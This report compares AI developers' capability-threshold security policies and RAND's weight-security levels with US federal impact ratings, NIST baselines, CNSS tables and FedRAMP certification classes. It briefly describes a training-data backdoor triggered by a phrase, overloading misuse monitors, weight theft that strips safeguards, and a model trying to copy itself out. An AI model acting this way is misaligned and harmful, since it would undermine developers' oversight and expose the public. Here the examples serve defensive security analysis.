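# Matching security requirements to AI capability levels, compared with US federal impact categorization

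## Capability thresholds, impact ratings and security baselines

Many frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, have published policies for the severe risks their models could pose. In most of these policies, the company promises to guard a model more closely once it can do something dangerous enough. US federal agencies instead choose a computer system's safeguards by judging how much harm would follow if someone leaked, altered or blocked the information it holds.

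Capability thresholds and federal impact ratings are both meant to keep an organization from protecting every system equally, which would mean spending too much on trivial systems and too little on important ones. Capability thresholds are based first on what an AI model can do, while federal ratings are based first on the harm a security breach could cause.

### Model weights

Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are the main thing a developer has to protect. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, gives the economic reason in a report on securing weights that many AI companies now use as a reference. The computing power to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, cost a reported $78 million, and for Google's Gemini Ultra it cost nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost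 less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations, and might work that out from the structure of the weights.

Stealing a model's weights also lets a thief avoid the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers don't hold the weights but send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can screen and record each request, block the answer or close the account. The developer can do none of this when a thief runs a copy on other hardware.

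A copy of the model keeps some safeguards, because the developer trained it to refuse certain requests and those refusals are part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can change them with further training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says weights need guarding because their release or alteration may let someone remove any safeguard, whether trained into the model or added around it.

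The developer cannot recall a leaked copy. By 2024, RAND could cite one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked permanently. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, which makes guarding any particular copy pointless. Promises to secure weights therefore matter only for models whose developers keep the weights private.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines another asset worth stealing besides model weights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better. A developer can keep weights as a single digital object on guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and it can leak in a conversation. Weights get most of the attention partly because they are easier to defend, since few people who use a model in their work need to read out the whole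 file.

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels of protection, enough to keep out cybercriminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

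### Three security objectives

Security can fail in ways other than theft. US federal law names three security objectives, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards for most federal systems, based its rating method on them. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, defines each objective and what it means to lose it.

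Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Its loss is unauthorized disclosure. Stolen weights are the plainest AI example.

Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys the information. Suppose an intruder slips altered examples into the training data, so that the finished model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Integrity has been lost even though nothing has leaked, and the developer may not know that the model was compromised.

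Availability means timely and reliable access. Many developers run monitoring software that checks a model's inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. An attacker can overload that software until it stops working without stealing or altering any data, but the developer must then either switch the model off or let it run unmonitored.

For each objective, a federal agency rates the harm a loss could do. The rating is low if the agency expects a limited adverse effect on its operations, its assets or individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. In NIST's examples, an organization can still carry out its main functions after a low-impact loss, though noticeably less well. A moderate-impact loss can significantly harm people, but a loss that could cause death or life-threatening injuries is rated high.

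AI developers' frameworks cover the three objectives less evenly. RAND limited its 2024 report to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, while acknowledging that a model's integrity and availability also matter. Google goes further and defines security measures as those that prevent the theft or unauthorized modification of weights. This definition covers the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, but not availability.

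### Controls, baselines and capability thresholds

A control is a single safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. Controls can be technical, like encryption, or concern people and procedures, like background checks. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sorts a large catalog of controls for federal use.

NIST publishes three security baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Some controls in the catalog are in none of the baselines, and an agency adds them where its circumstances require. It can also remove or change baseline controls if it records a defensible reason. NIST calls this tailoring.

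Here "baseline" always means a starting set of controls. AI developers also use the word for a point of comparison. For example, when Google writes of the additional harm a model might cause, it means harm beyond a baseline without generative AI.

A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then finds the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Google runs tests called early warning evaluations to find out whether a model is close to a threshold. It also sets an alert somewhat below each one, in case a model crosses the threshold between full assessments.

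Most developers watch for similar dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. The dangers it found most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The thresholds are mostly defined in words. For example, OpenAI's policy at the time set one at meaningful help that would enable a novice with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. Deciding whether a model has reached such a threshold takes judgment as well as test scores.

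Capability thresholds and impact levels both sort things into grades and lead to safeguards. An impact level measures the harm from losing something the organization needs to protect, whereas a capability threshold marks something the model can do, whether or not anyone breaks in.

### Security and deployment safeguards

Developers therefore need deployment safeguards as well as security. These are measures against harmful use through normal access, such as a customer with a valid account getting a model's help with a weapon. Google lists training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, acting against abusive accounts, verifying who users are, and finding and fixing "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

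Security measures guard against theft and tampering, usually by people, though Google notes that the same measures also guard against a model that tries to copy itself out. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, all contain deployment safeguards, eleven contain measures to protect weights, and nine set capability thresholds.

The two kinds of protection depend on each other. If security is weak, a thief can steal the model's weights and run the model without its deployment safeguards. Those safeguards also run on computers that someone could attack, as in the example of the flooded monitoring software. If a developer protects the weights but neglects the servers that screen requests, an attacker could still get around the safeguards.

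Federal impact ratings cover unauthorized disclosure, unauthorized change and disruption of access. They were not designed for misuse by customers with valid accounts, since a model can give them a harmful answer without any of these happening. Any benefit from borrowing the federal method is therefore likely to be mainly in security.

### Two chains of reasoning

With these terms in place, the two methods can stand next to each other.

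| Step | Federal agency | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The information a system holds | What a model can do |
| Middle step | How much harm would follow if the information leaked, changed or became unreachable | Who might steal or misuse the model, and how capable they are |
| Result | A baseline of controls, which the agency then tailors | A level of protection for the weights, plus deployment safeguards |
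| Where harm comes in | In the rating of each objective | In the definition of the threshold |
| Where the attacker comes in | Mostly during tailoring | Before the choice of protection |

In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement organization with extremely sensitive investigative files rates the harm from disclosure as high and the harm from tampering or lost access as moderate. Under the federal "high-water mark" rule, the highest rating applies to the whole system, so the organization starts from the high-impact baseline for a system holding those files, without having identified any likely attackers.

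Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to severely increase expected harm. Google reasons that a leak of such a model could be very damaging because defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build. But it judges that the people who would gain most from the help are unlikely to pose much of a theft threat at the third of RAND's five grades of attacker, so it recommends a level of protection somewhat above RAND's second. If Google had judged the likely thieves differently, it would have recommended a different level for the same model and the same possible harm.

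Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask the general question behind this approach, which is what an organization would have to do to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. They leave it to others to decide which assets deserve the effort. Federal categorization instead grades how much a loss would matter, and a rating of high is the same whether the likely intruder is a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service.

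Each method is strong roughly where the other is weak, so adopting all or part of the federal process might give AI frameworks a better structure. A developer could rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately for its weights, training data and monitoring systems, without adopting the high-water mark. It could also start from a published baseline and record every departure from it, while still using capability thresholds to decide when stronger protection is due. NIST lets private organizations use its baselines voluntarily, so no change in the law would be needed. It is still unclear whether the borrowed parts would lead a developer to protect something it now neglects, or would only relabel protections it already has.

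## The federal method from three ratings to one baseline

To choose safeguards for a computer system, a federal agency lists the types of information the system holds and rates each type for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It takes the highest rating for each of these three objectives, and the highest of the three becomes the impact level of the whole system. Each impact level has its own baseline set of safeguards, which the agency tailors to the system.

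NIST spread these steps over four documents. FIPS 199 defines the ratings. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), usually called FIPS 200, combines them into one impact level and requires agencies to use the matching baseline. SP 800-60 helps agencies identify and rate their information, and SP 800-53B, the 2020 document introduced above, contains the baselines and the tailoring rules. The two FIPS standards are mandatory for federal agencies, and the law behind them allows no waivers. They don't cover classified information or national security systems, such as those for intelligence work and weapons.

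### Identifying the information

An information type is a category such as medical, financial or investigative information. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (SP 800-60, 2008) lists 98 types tied to government missions and dozens more for support work such as budgeting, debt collection and help desks. A single system is likely to hold only a few. Agencies can add types that are missing from the list, though NIST admits that the right level of detail is hard to find. If the categories are too broad, advice about them is too general to use, but a separate entry for every piece of government information would be unwieldy and constantly out of date.

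The agency also decides where one system ends and the next begins, generally at a security perimeter. The highest rating inside the perimeter applies to everything in it. An agency that moves its most sensitive files to a separate system can therefore keep the rest at a lower impact level, as long as someone who broke into the original system could not reach the files from there.

The list of information types is old, and NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft, proposes a new one but leaves out the recommended ratings.

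### Rating the harm

To separate the three ratings, NIST gives examples of four kinds of harm in FIPS 199.

| Kind of harm | Low ("limited") | Moderate ("serious") | High ("severe or catastrophic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the organization's work | Primary functions continue, but their effectiveness is "noticeably reduced" | Primary functions continue, but their effectiveness is "significantly reduced" | The organization is "not able to perform one or more of its primary functions" |
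| To its assets | "Minor damage" | "Significant damage" | "Major damage" |
| To its finances | "Minor financial loss" | "Significant financial loss" | "Major financial loss" |
| To individuals | "Minor harm" | "Significant harm", but no "loss of life or serious life threatening injuries" | Harm involving "loss of life or serious life threatening injuries" |

One kind of harm is enough to justify a rating. The line between moderate and high is fairly clear when lives are at risk or a primary function stops. For money and assets, NIST describes the levels only with adjectives, so two agencies could rate the same loss differently. The high level also has no upper limit, so an event that kills one person gets the same rating as one that kills thousands.

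The definitions in FIPS 199 cover harm to the organization's operations, its assets and individuals. They do not limit "individuals" to the agency's own staff, and NIST wants agencies to apply them with the overall national interest in mind. SP 800-53B adds other organizations and the nation to the list. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, the control that requires agencies to categorize their systems, also calls for them to consider harm to other organizations and potential national-level harm. An agency therefore can't rate a system low just because outsiders would bear the damage. An AI developer borrowing the method would need this wider reading, since many of the people a stolen model could hurt have no connection with the company.

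The ratings measure how bad a breach would be, regardless of how likely it is. Agencies generally don't count measures that would reduce the harm, either. If losing a database would stop an agency's work, a good backup doesn't justify a lower availability rating. The agency considers threats and weaknesses later, when it assesses its overall risk.

SP 800-60 provides questions to help agencies rate the impact for each objective. For confidentiality, NIST asks how a malicious adversary could use the disclosed information to do harm, including by taking control of other assets, and whether disclosure would break a law. Integrity failures usually do the most damage when someone acts on altered information or passes it on, and they can be catastrophic if nobody notices the change. For availability, the impact depends largely on how long the outage lasts. Most short outages do limited harm, but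 an agency may not be able to restore time-critical information before serious harm occurs. None of the questions concern how skilled or well funded an adversary might be.

A second volume of SP 800-60 recommends a provisional level for each information type on each objective, though NIST cautioned that the reasoning behind the recommendations would need several rounds of review. The agency then adjusts these levels to its own circumstances and records its reasons. Ratings can change over the life of the information. In one of NIST's examples, a policy has moderate confidentiality and integrity ratings while officials are drafting it. Its confidentiality rating falls to low once it is in force, and its integrity rating falls to low when it is no longer in use. Some kinds of information have a usual minimum, such as moderate confidentiality for systems that hold trade secrets.

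NIST warns that a wrong categorization can make an agency waste money overprotecting a system or leave important operations exposed, and that such mistakes compound across an organization. It recommends a formal process for checking ratings against the agency's priorities, and a review at least every three years or whenever the system changes significantly. This advice does not measure how often agencies miscategorize systems. When NIST issued its 2024 draft, it was still asking organizations how they use SP 800-60 and what works well in it.

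### From many ratings to one impact level

Let r(t, o) be the rating of information type t on security objective o, where low < moderate < high. For a system that holds n types of information, the rating on each objective is

S(o) = max { r(1, o), r(2, o), …, r(n, o) }

and the impact level of the whole system is

L = max { S(C), S(I), S(A) }

where C, I and A are confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIPS 199 supplies the maximum across information types, and FIPS 200 the maximum across objectives. Public information can have a confidentiality rating of "not applicable", but a whole system can't, because every system has files of its own to protect, such as passwords and network settings. S(o) is therefore never below low.

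Officials may raise S(o) before they calculate L because harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined, or because a system gives access to more important systems or would be very expensive to replace. Shared infrastructure, such as an agency's network, takes the highest ratings of the systems it supports.

In FIPS 199, NIST works through the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The control system holds live sensor readings and routine administrative information.

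| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Highest rating for each objective | Low | High | High |
| After adjustment by management | Moderate | High | High |

The plant's managers raise confidentiality from low to moderate because an intruder could exploit information about the control system itself. The example in FIPS 199 ends with these three ratings. Under FIPS 200, the highest rating sets the system's impact level, so this is a high-impact system and the plant starts from the high baseline. It would have done so without the managers' adjustment, which affects only how the plant may tailor the baseline.

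NIST justifies the high-water mark on the grounds that, in most cases, a compromise of one of the three objectives ultimately affects the others. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password (a loss of confidentiality) can then alter files or shut the system down. This is a good reason to protect every objective, but it doesn't show that all three need equally strong protection. An attacker who copies a file of model weights leaves the original intact and available, even if the same access could also have allowed sabotage.

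Taking the maximum across objectives discards a lot of detail. Three possible levels for each of three objectives give 27 combinations. Only one of them, low on every objective, produces a low-impact system. Seven produce a moderate-impact system, and the remaining 19 produce a high-impact system. In 12 of those 19, only one objective is high. A system rated high for confidentiality and low for the other two objectives gets the same starting controls as one rated high on all three.

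These figures count combinations, not real systems. Although 70 percent of the combinations come out high, the share of federal systems that do could be far smaller, because agencies may have many routine systems with three low ratings.

NIST's control enhancement RA-2(1), an optional addition to the categorization control, lets an agency divide moderate-impact systems into low-moderate, moderate-moderate and high-moderate. The agency can divide high-impact systems in the same way, which helps it identify those that adversaries would most like to reach or whose loss would hurt the whole government. It can then use these finer grades to direct its spending and tailor its controls.

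RA-2(1) adds grades of overall importance but does not restore the separate ratings. Two systems could both be "high-high", one because its data must stay confidential and the other because it must stay available. The enhancement provides no set test for distinguishing moderate-high systems from high-high ones, and the new grades have no baselines of their own. *RA-2 Security Categorization* refers agencies to CNSSI 1253, the instruction for national security systems, if they want to keep the objectives separate.

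### The three baselines

cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an online reference to NIST's controls, gives the size of each baseline. The totals include enhancements, which add to or strengthen a basic control.

| Baseline | Controls and enhancements | Increase over the baseline below |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | |
| Moderate | 287 | 138 |
| High | 370 | 83 |

The step from low to moderate is much bigger than the step from moderate to high. Even the high baseline contains only a little over a third of NIST's catalog, which has 1,014 active controls and enhancements according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services. NIST last added to the catalog in August 2025, according to the page for its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), but did not change the baselines then.

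The access rules illustrate how the baselines differ. All three baselines in SP 800-53B require an agency to manage its user accounts. The moderate and high baselines also require separation of duties, which keeps one person from controlling every stage of a sensitive task, and least privilege, which limits people to the access they need. Only the high baseline requires monitoring accounts for unusual behavior. None of the three requires dual authorization, in which two people must approve an action. A developer that wanted this control on access to its weights would have to add it, even after rating the weights high.

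FIPS 200 also sets minimum assurance requirements for each baseline. Agencies must list the controls and have evidence that they work.

### Tailoring the baseline

Agencies must use every control in their baseline unless the tailoring guidance allows an exception. NIST expects them to account for each control, record the reason for any they remove, and have the responsible officials approve the result. Agencies may consider cost when deciding, but they must keep the controls that a law or policy requires.

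The tailoring rule with the most bearing on the high-water mark concerns controls that serve only one or two objectives. An agency may lower such a control to the level of the objective it serves, or modify or remove it if the lower baseline does not contain it. Three conditions apply:

- The change must reflect the rating that the objective had before the agency took the maximum across objectives.
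- An assessment of risk must support it.
- It must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information within the system.

In NIST's example, a system is moderate-impact because of its confidentiality or integrity rating, but its availability rating is low. CP-2(1), an enhancement to the control on contingency plans, is in the moderate baseline but not the low one. Because it supports only availability, the agency may be able to leave it out.

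The rule restores a little of the detail that the high-water mark discards. NIST's list of candidates has 10 controls and enhancements that serve only confidentiality, 7 that serve only integrity and 39 that serve only availability, 31 of which concern contingency planning. Only one of the 56 candidates is an access control, probably because keeping intruders out protects against leaks, tampering and disruption at once.

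If a system is rated high for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability, its owner could use this list to lower at most the 46 items that serve only integrity or only availability. At least 324 of the 370 items in the high baseline would remain unchanged. At the power plant, integrity and availability are both high, so the owner could lower only the ten confidentiality items, and the managers' adjustment means those could go no lower than moderate.

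Other exceptions depend on what the system is and where it operates. Agencies need to apply a control only to the parts of a system that perform the relevant function, and rules about wireless networks don't apply to a system that has no wireless network. NIST also allows changes for technology that differs from an ordinary office network, such as sensors, printers, or systems with no outside connection. An agency may drop a control that would interfere with its mission or endanger people, subject to any legal requirements.

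If the agency can't use a control but still needs the protection, it chooses a compensating control, a substitute that gives comparable protection. A small organization without enough staff to separate duties might audit its records more often or screen its employees more strictly. For some real-time systems, NIST suggests extra physical security in place of a device lock. This could suit the power plant, where an operator locked out of a screen might be unable to respond to a fault. The agency should look for a substitute in NIST's catalog before turning to other sources. It has to explain why it couldn't use the original control and how the substitute meets the requirement, and then accept whatever risk remains.

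Many systems can share a control, which NIST calls a common control. If one office runs the guards and locks for a building, every system in the building can inherit that protection, and each system's owner only has to check that it is good enough. NIST notes that common controls save money and tend to be more consistent than separate versions.

Some controls contain blanks for the agency to fill in, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. Once the agency chooses a value, that value becomes part of the control. Two agencies can therefore use the same control and have very different protection. NIST encourages organizations that work together to agree on values. Agencies can also write more detailed instructions for implementing a control, as long as they don't change its intent.

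If a risk assessment shows that the baseline is insufficient against a particular threat, the agency adds controls from the catalog. A group with common needs can publish its changes as an overlay, so that its members don't each have to work them out.

### What the baselines assume

NIST designed the baselines in SP 800-53B for ordinary organizational systems. It assumes that a system keeps information for days or longer, has several users, must hide some information from some of them, and uses general-purpose equipment on a network. It also assumes that the organization has the money and staff to implement the controls. Federal agencies generally do, but NIST notes that towns and small businesses may not. If an assumption does not hold, some of the baseline controls may not apply.

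NIST lists other circumstances that the baselines do not address. These include insider threats, advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who get into a network and stay there), classified information, information that needs special protection by law, and links between systems in different security domains. NIST says that an organization will probably need additional controls if any of these is present.

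The baselines still offer some protection against insiders and advanced attackers. Separation of duties limits what a disloyal employee can do alone, and monitoring for unusual account activity can expose an intruder who has stolen someone's login. But NIST did not assume, even for the high baseline, that such people are already inside. An organization that expects foreign intelligence services to target it, or that worries about its own staff, has to treat the high baseline as a minimum and use its own risk assessment to decide how much to add.

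## Two federal departures from the single level

Under the high-water mark, every federal system gets one impact level. Two parts of the US government have decided that a single level is not enough for their purposes. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for systems used in areas such as intelligence and weapons, keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate through the selection of controls. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, dropped the labels Low, Moderate and High in 2026 because people thought they showed whether a service was safe to use.

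### Three ratings for national security systems

CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually called CNSSI 1253, covers every national security system and overrides NIST's documents where they differ. It follows NIST's method for rating confidentiality, integrity, and availability but omits the last step, which would reduce the three ratings to one. Each system keeps all three ratings, written as letters in that order. A system that relays warnings to military units might be M-M-H (moderate, moderate, high), because its messages are only moderately sensitive but an outage could cost lives.

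Officials may not change these ratings just to get stricter or looser controls. Any such adjustment to the controls has to wait until they tailor the baseline, when they must record their reasons. The rating therefore remains a judgment about harm, separate from the agency's choice of controls.

CNSS says that keeping the ratings separate lets it assign controls to baselines more precisely and leaves agencies with less tailoring to do afterwards. CNSS did much of the sorting in advance by deciding which objectives each control in its baselines serves. It gives no figures on how much work this saves.

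### Nine columns of controls

CNSS lists NIST's controls in 20 tables, one for each family, such as access control or contingency planning. Each control has nine columns beside it, one for each combination of objective and impact level. A mark in a column means a system with that rating on that objective needs the control. An X marks a control from NIST's baselines, and a plus sign marks one that CNSS added.

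To find the starting set, a system's owner reads down three of the nine columns and takes every control with a mark in at least one of them. Let C(c) be the set of controls that CNSS marks for confidentiality at level c, and define I(i) and A(a) in the same way for integrity and availability. The security baseline is then the union of the three sets:

B(c, i, a) = C(c) ∪ I(i) ∪ A(a)

A control that appears in two of the sets counts once. CNSS also adds a group of privacy controls that every national security system needs. Nine columns are enough to define a baseline for each of the 27 combinations of ratings.

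A separate rating can also change how strictly an agency applies a control. CNSS sets many of the values that NIST leaves open, and for one control the value depends only on the integrity rating. Agencies must review changes to a system once a year if its integrity rating is low, every quarter if it is moderate and every month if it is high.

The plus signs mostly reflect CNSS's assumption, which NIST doesn't make, that insider threats exist and that advanced attackers may already be inside the network. CNSS therefore requires separation of duties, least privilege and monitoring for unusual account activity even at the low level for confidentiality or integrity, while NIST leaves all three out of its low baseline. CNSS also requires measures to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of data) at every confidentiality level, a control that none of NIST's baselines includes. At high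 integrity, two people must approve certain actions on audit records, but CNSS doesn't require dual authorization for access to data in general. It describes its additions as minimal protection against these threats.

### A worked example

Because of these additions, an M-M-H system under CNSS's rules can need controls that a civilian high-impact system does not. Isolating the effect of the high-water mark therefore requires a comparison that uses only CNSS's tables. If CNSS had kept the high-water mark, the M-M-H system would need the same controls as an H-H-H system. The table below shows ten controls for both cases and for H-M-M, where only confidentiality is high.

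| Control | Where CNSS requires it | M-M-H | H-M-M | H-H-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-2(2), planning enough capacity for an emergency | High availability | Yes | No | Yes |
| CP-7(4), keeping a backup processing site ready for use | High availability | Yes | No | Yes |
| CP-8(3), using separate main and backup telecom providers | High availability | Yes | No | Yes |
| CP-10(4), restoring the system within a set time | High availability | Yes | No | Yes |
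| SC-3, isolating security functions from the rest of the system | High confidentiality or integrity | No | Yes | Yes |
| SC-24, failing into a known, safe state | High confidentiality or integrity | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-4(4), stopping encrypted traffic from evading checks | High confidentiality or integrity | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-6(3), limiting powerful commands sent over a network | High confidentiality or integrity | No | Yes | Yes |
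| AU-9(3), protecting audit records with cryptography | High integrity | No | No | Yes |
| CA-8, penetration testing | Any high rating | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Compared with an M-M-M system, the M-M-H system adds the four contingency controls at the top of the table and penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. Unlike an H-H-H system, it doesn't need SC-3, SC-24, AC-4(4), AC-6(3) or AU-9(3). Its owner doesn't have to justify leaving these out, because they aren't in its baseline.

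The H-M-M system does not need the contingency controls or AU-9(3), but it does need SC-3 and the other controls that CNSS lists under both confidentiality and integrity, because a high rating for either is enough to require them. As with NIST's tailoring rule, the controls that an AI developer worried mainly about theft of its weights could omit would therefore be mostly those that keep a system running.

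### The cost of three ratings

Keeping the objectives separate makes CNSSI 1253 long and hard to maintain. Its main text takes 12 pages and its tables more than 130. CNSS had to decide which objectives every control in its baselines serves, and some of its decisions are debatable. For example, it lists system backups under confidentiality as well as integrity and availability, although a backup mostly helps with the last two. CNSS also has to update the tables when NIST changes its catalog. The tables date from July 2022 and predate the controls NIST added in August 2025.

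Agencies still have to tailor the baselines when they use three ratings. CNSS acknowledges that few systems fit all the assumptions behind its baselines, which don't cover classified information or links between different security domains. Agencies use overlays for these, and if two overlays conflict, officials have to decide which one applies. CNSS lets an agency remove a control if the risk it addresses is absent. If the agency lacks the money or staff for a control, the control still applies, and the agency has to record the gap.

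The extra work is probably manageable for a large organization that already keeps an inventory of its controls, but a smaller one might do better with a single baseline and a short list of exceptions. CNSS has worked out a complete method in which each security objective keeps its own rating, and that rating determines the controls for that objective. An AI developer could reuse the CNSS tables, and a standard written for SL5, the highest of RAND's five levels of protection, already draws on them.

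### From impact levels to Certification Classes

CNSS's tables also have a column for assurance, which CNSS defines as the grounds for justified confidence that a security claim is true. A tick in that column means that the control helps provide such confidence. Penetration testing has a tick because it helps establish whether the other defenses work. An agency that wants more assurance can add ticked controls, but CNSS does not give the system an assurance rating. FedRAMP has now made assurance the main subject of its label.

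When a federal agency uses a commercial cloud service, the service becomes part of the agency's system. FedRAMP collects security information about the service in a standard package, so agencies don't each have to gather it. Each agency must still review the package, decide whether the risk is acceptable for its own purposes, and authorize its system to operate.

For years, the packages carried labels based on NIST's impact levels, such as "FedRAMP Moderate". In February 2026, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would replace these labels with Certification Classes A to D, and its new rules took effect on July 4. Class A is a new starting point for pilots. Its requirements include a recent review under another scheme, such as SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial security audit. Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to the old Low, Moderate and High.

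FedRAMP stresses that a Certification Class indicates "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security or protection provided". The class describes how much information the provider has promised to supply about its service, how often, and of what quality, whereas an impact level describes potential harm. According to FedRAMP, many services with excellent security apply only for Class A or B because supplying more evidence would raise their prices.

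FedRAMP also publishes a "presumption of adequacy," a rough guide to where each class is likely to give an agency enough information.

| Class | Low-impact systems | Moderate-impact systems | High-impact systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and uses with very little risk | Not generally presumed adequate | Not generally presumed adequate |
| B | Most | Some, with compensating controls | Some, with compensating controls |
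| C | Most | Most | Some, with compensating controls |
| D | Most | Most | Most |

Even Class D is presumed adequate only for "most" systems, and Class B can be enough for some high-impact ones. The guide is also not entirely settled. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, written for cloud providers, Class A has enough information for some uses at all three impact levels. An agency therefore can't use the table alone to decide whether a class is adequate and has to review the package.

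### Why FedRAMP changed the labels

The old labels led people to think that FedRAMP had made a decision that belongs to each agency. FedRAMP's original proposal describes cloud providers and federal employees who believed that FedRAMP approval let any agency start using a service at once. Some agency security officials adopted services without reading the package because they assumed someone else was overseeing the risk. FedRAMP does not estimate how common these mistakes were, but it found the same misconception in many public comments on its proposal.

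Another reason is legal, since FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* points out that FIPS 200 requires agencies to set an impact level for each of their own systems. FedRAMP can't do this for them because it doesn't know what information an agency will put into a service or how the agency will configure it. The same service might hold public documents for one agency and medical records for another.

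The old labels also matched agencies' systems only loosely in practice. Providers tailor their controls, so two services that started from the same baseline can differ. Agencies can use a lower-rated service inside a higher-impact system if they add compensating controls or limit the information that reaches it, and FedRAMP encourages this. A system rated high overall can therefore include cloud services below the highest class.

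FedRAMP first proposed six numbered levels. Two of them would have gone to providers that had also followed nearly all of FedRAMP's recommendations and avoided corrective action for a year. Many commenters thought this meant new requirements for everyone, and FedRAMP dropped the idea. It also dropped the word "level" and the numbers because the Defense Department already has its own numbered impact levels.

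### How far a class measures assurance

FedRAMP now runs two kinds of certification. The newer one, called 20x, fits FedRAMP's claim about assurance well. Providers report on a set of Key Security Indicators, which cover matters such as logging changes and restricting network traffic. FedRAMP (2026) recommends at least one automated check of each indicator for Class B, and requires at least two for Class C and four for Class D. Class C providers must also supply at least six months of past results, and Class D providers at least 18 months. A new service can be certified before it has such a history if its provider can collect one and agrees to do so.

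Providers in higher classes also have to report incidents faster. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a Class D provider has 15 minutes to make its first report of a serious incident that affects federal data. A Class A or B provider has one business day to report an incident with minimal effect.

The older kind of certification, Rev5, fits the claim less well. Its classes still come with lists of NIST controls that grow longer from B to D. Class C adds separation of duties and least privilege, and Class D adds measures against exfiltration. FedRAMP requires providers to account for these controls in a record of their security decisions. This is partly a demand for evidence, but a provider that has to account for more controls will probably put more of them in place. A Rev5 class therefore still reflects protection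 to some degree, as well as assurance. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

FedRAMP acknowledges that its classes "loosely align" with NIST's three baselines, and it lets agencies use them to gauge roughly how much a provider has invested in security. It also still uses the old labels. In July 2026 it named ten services that had failed to answer its test messages and listed their classes under the heading "Impact Level", with entries such as "Class C (Moderate)". A week later, FedRAMP (2026) wrote on its blog that Class C "replaces the FedRAMP Moderate impact level".

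The classes have understandably confused outsiders. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, for example, describes them as representing "the level of security to be provided by the cloud service", a reading FedRAMP rejects. It is too early to tell whether agencies will use the new labels correctly, because FedRAMP did not begin accepting applications for Classes B and C under 20x until the end of August 2026, and planned only to pilot Class D by the end of the year.

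### Recording protection and assurance separately

Despite these inconsistencies, protection and assurance are different, and either can be strong while the other is weak. One company might guard its servers well but let no outsider inspect them, while another might publish detailed test results that reveal serious weaknesses. An agency can conclude from a low Certification Class only that it has less evidence to go on, not which kind of company it is dealing with.

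FedRAMP's Rev5 rules allow for this difference. A provider without an agency sponsor can get at most Class C. If it has put in place controls suited to high-impact systems, beyond what FedRAMP certified, it can describe them in an addendum, and an agency with such a system can take them into account.

AI developers could keep the same two records, one stating which attackers their security should withstand and the other stating who has tested it, how recently and with how much access. The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times reported were judgments about protection, while Anthropic's objection to them was about assurance, and a single level can't express both.

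## RAND's security levels, defined by the attacker

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Many AI developers use this scale. US federal agencies instead choose their starting controls by rating potential harm, and they don't have to name an attacker.

### Five classes of attacker

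To define the levels, RAND first sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It compares each class with a team of a given size and skill, working with a given amount of time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these definitions in their 2026 report on research know-how.

| Class | Comparable team | Time | Budget, up to | Advantages at the start | Typical attackers |
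|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals, and skilled groups making a low-priority attempt |
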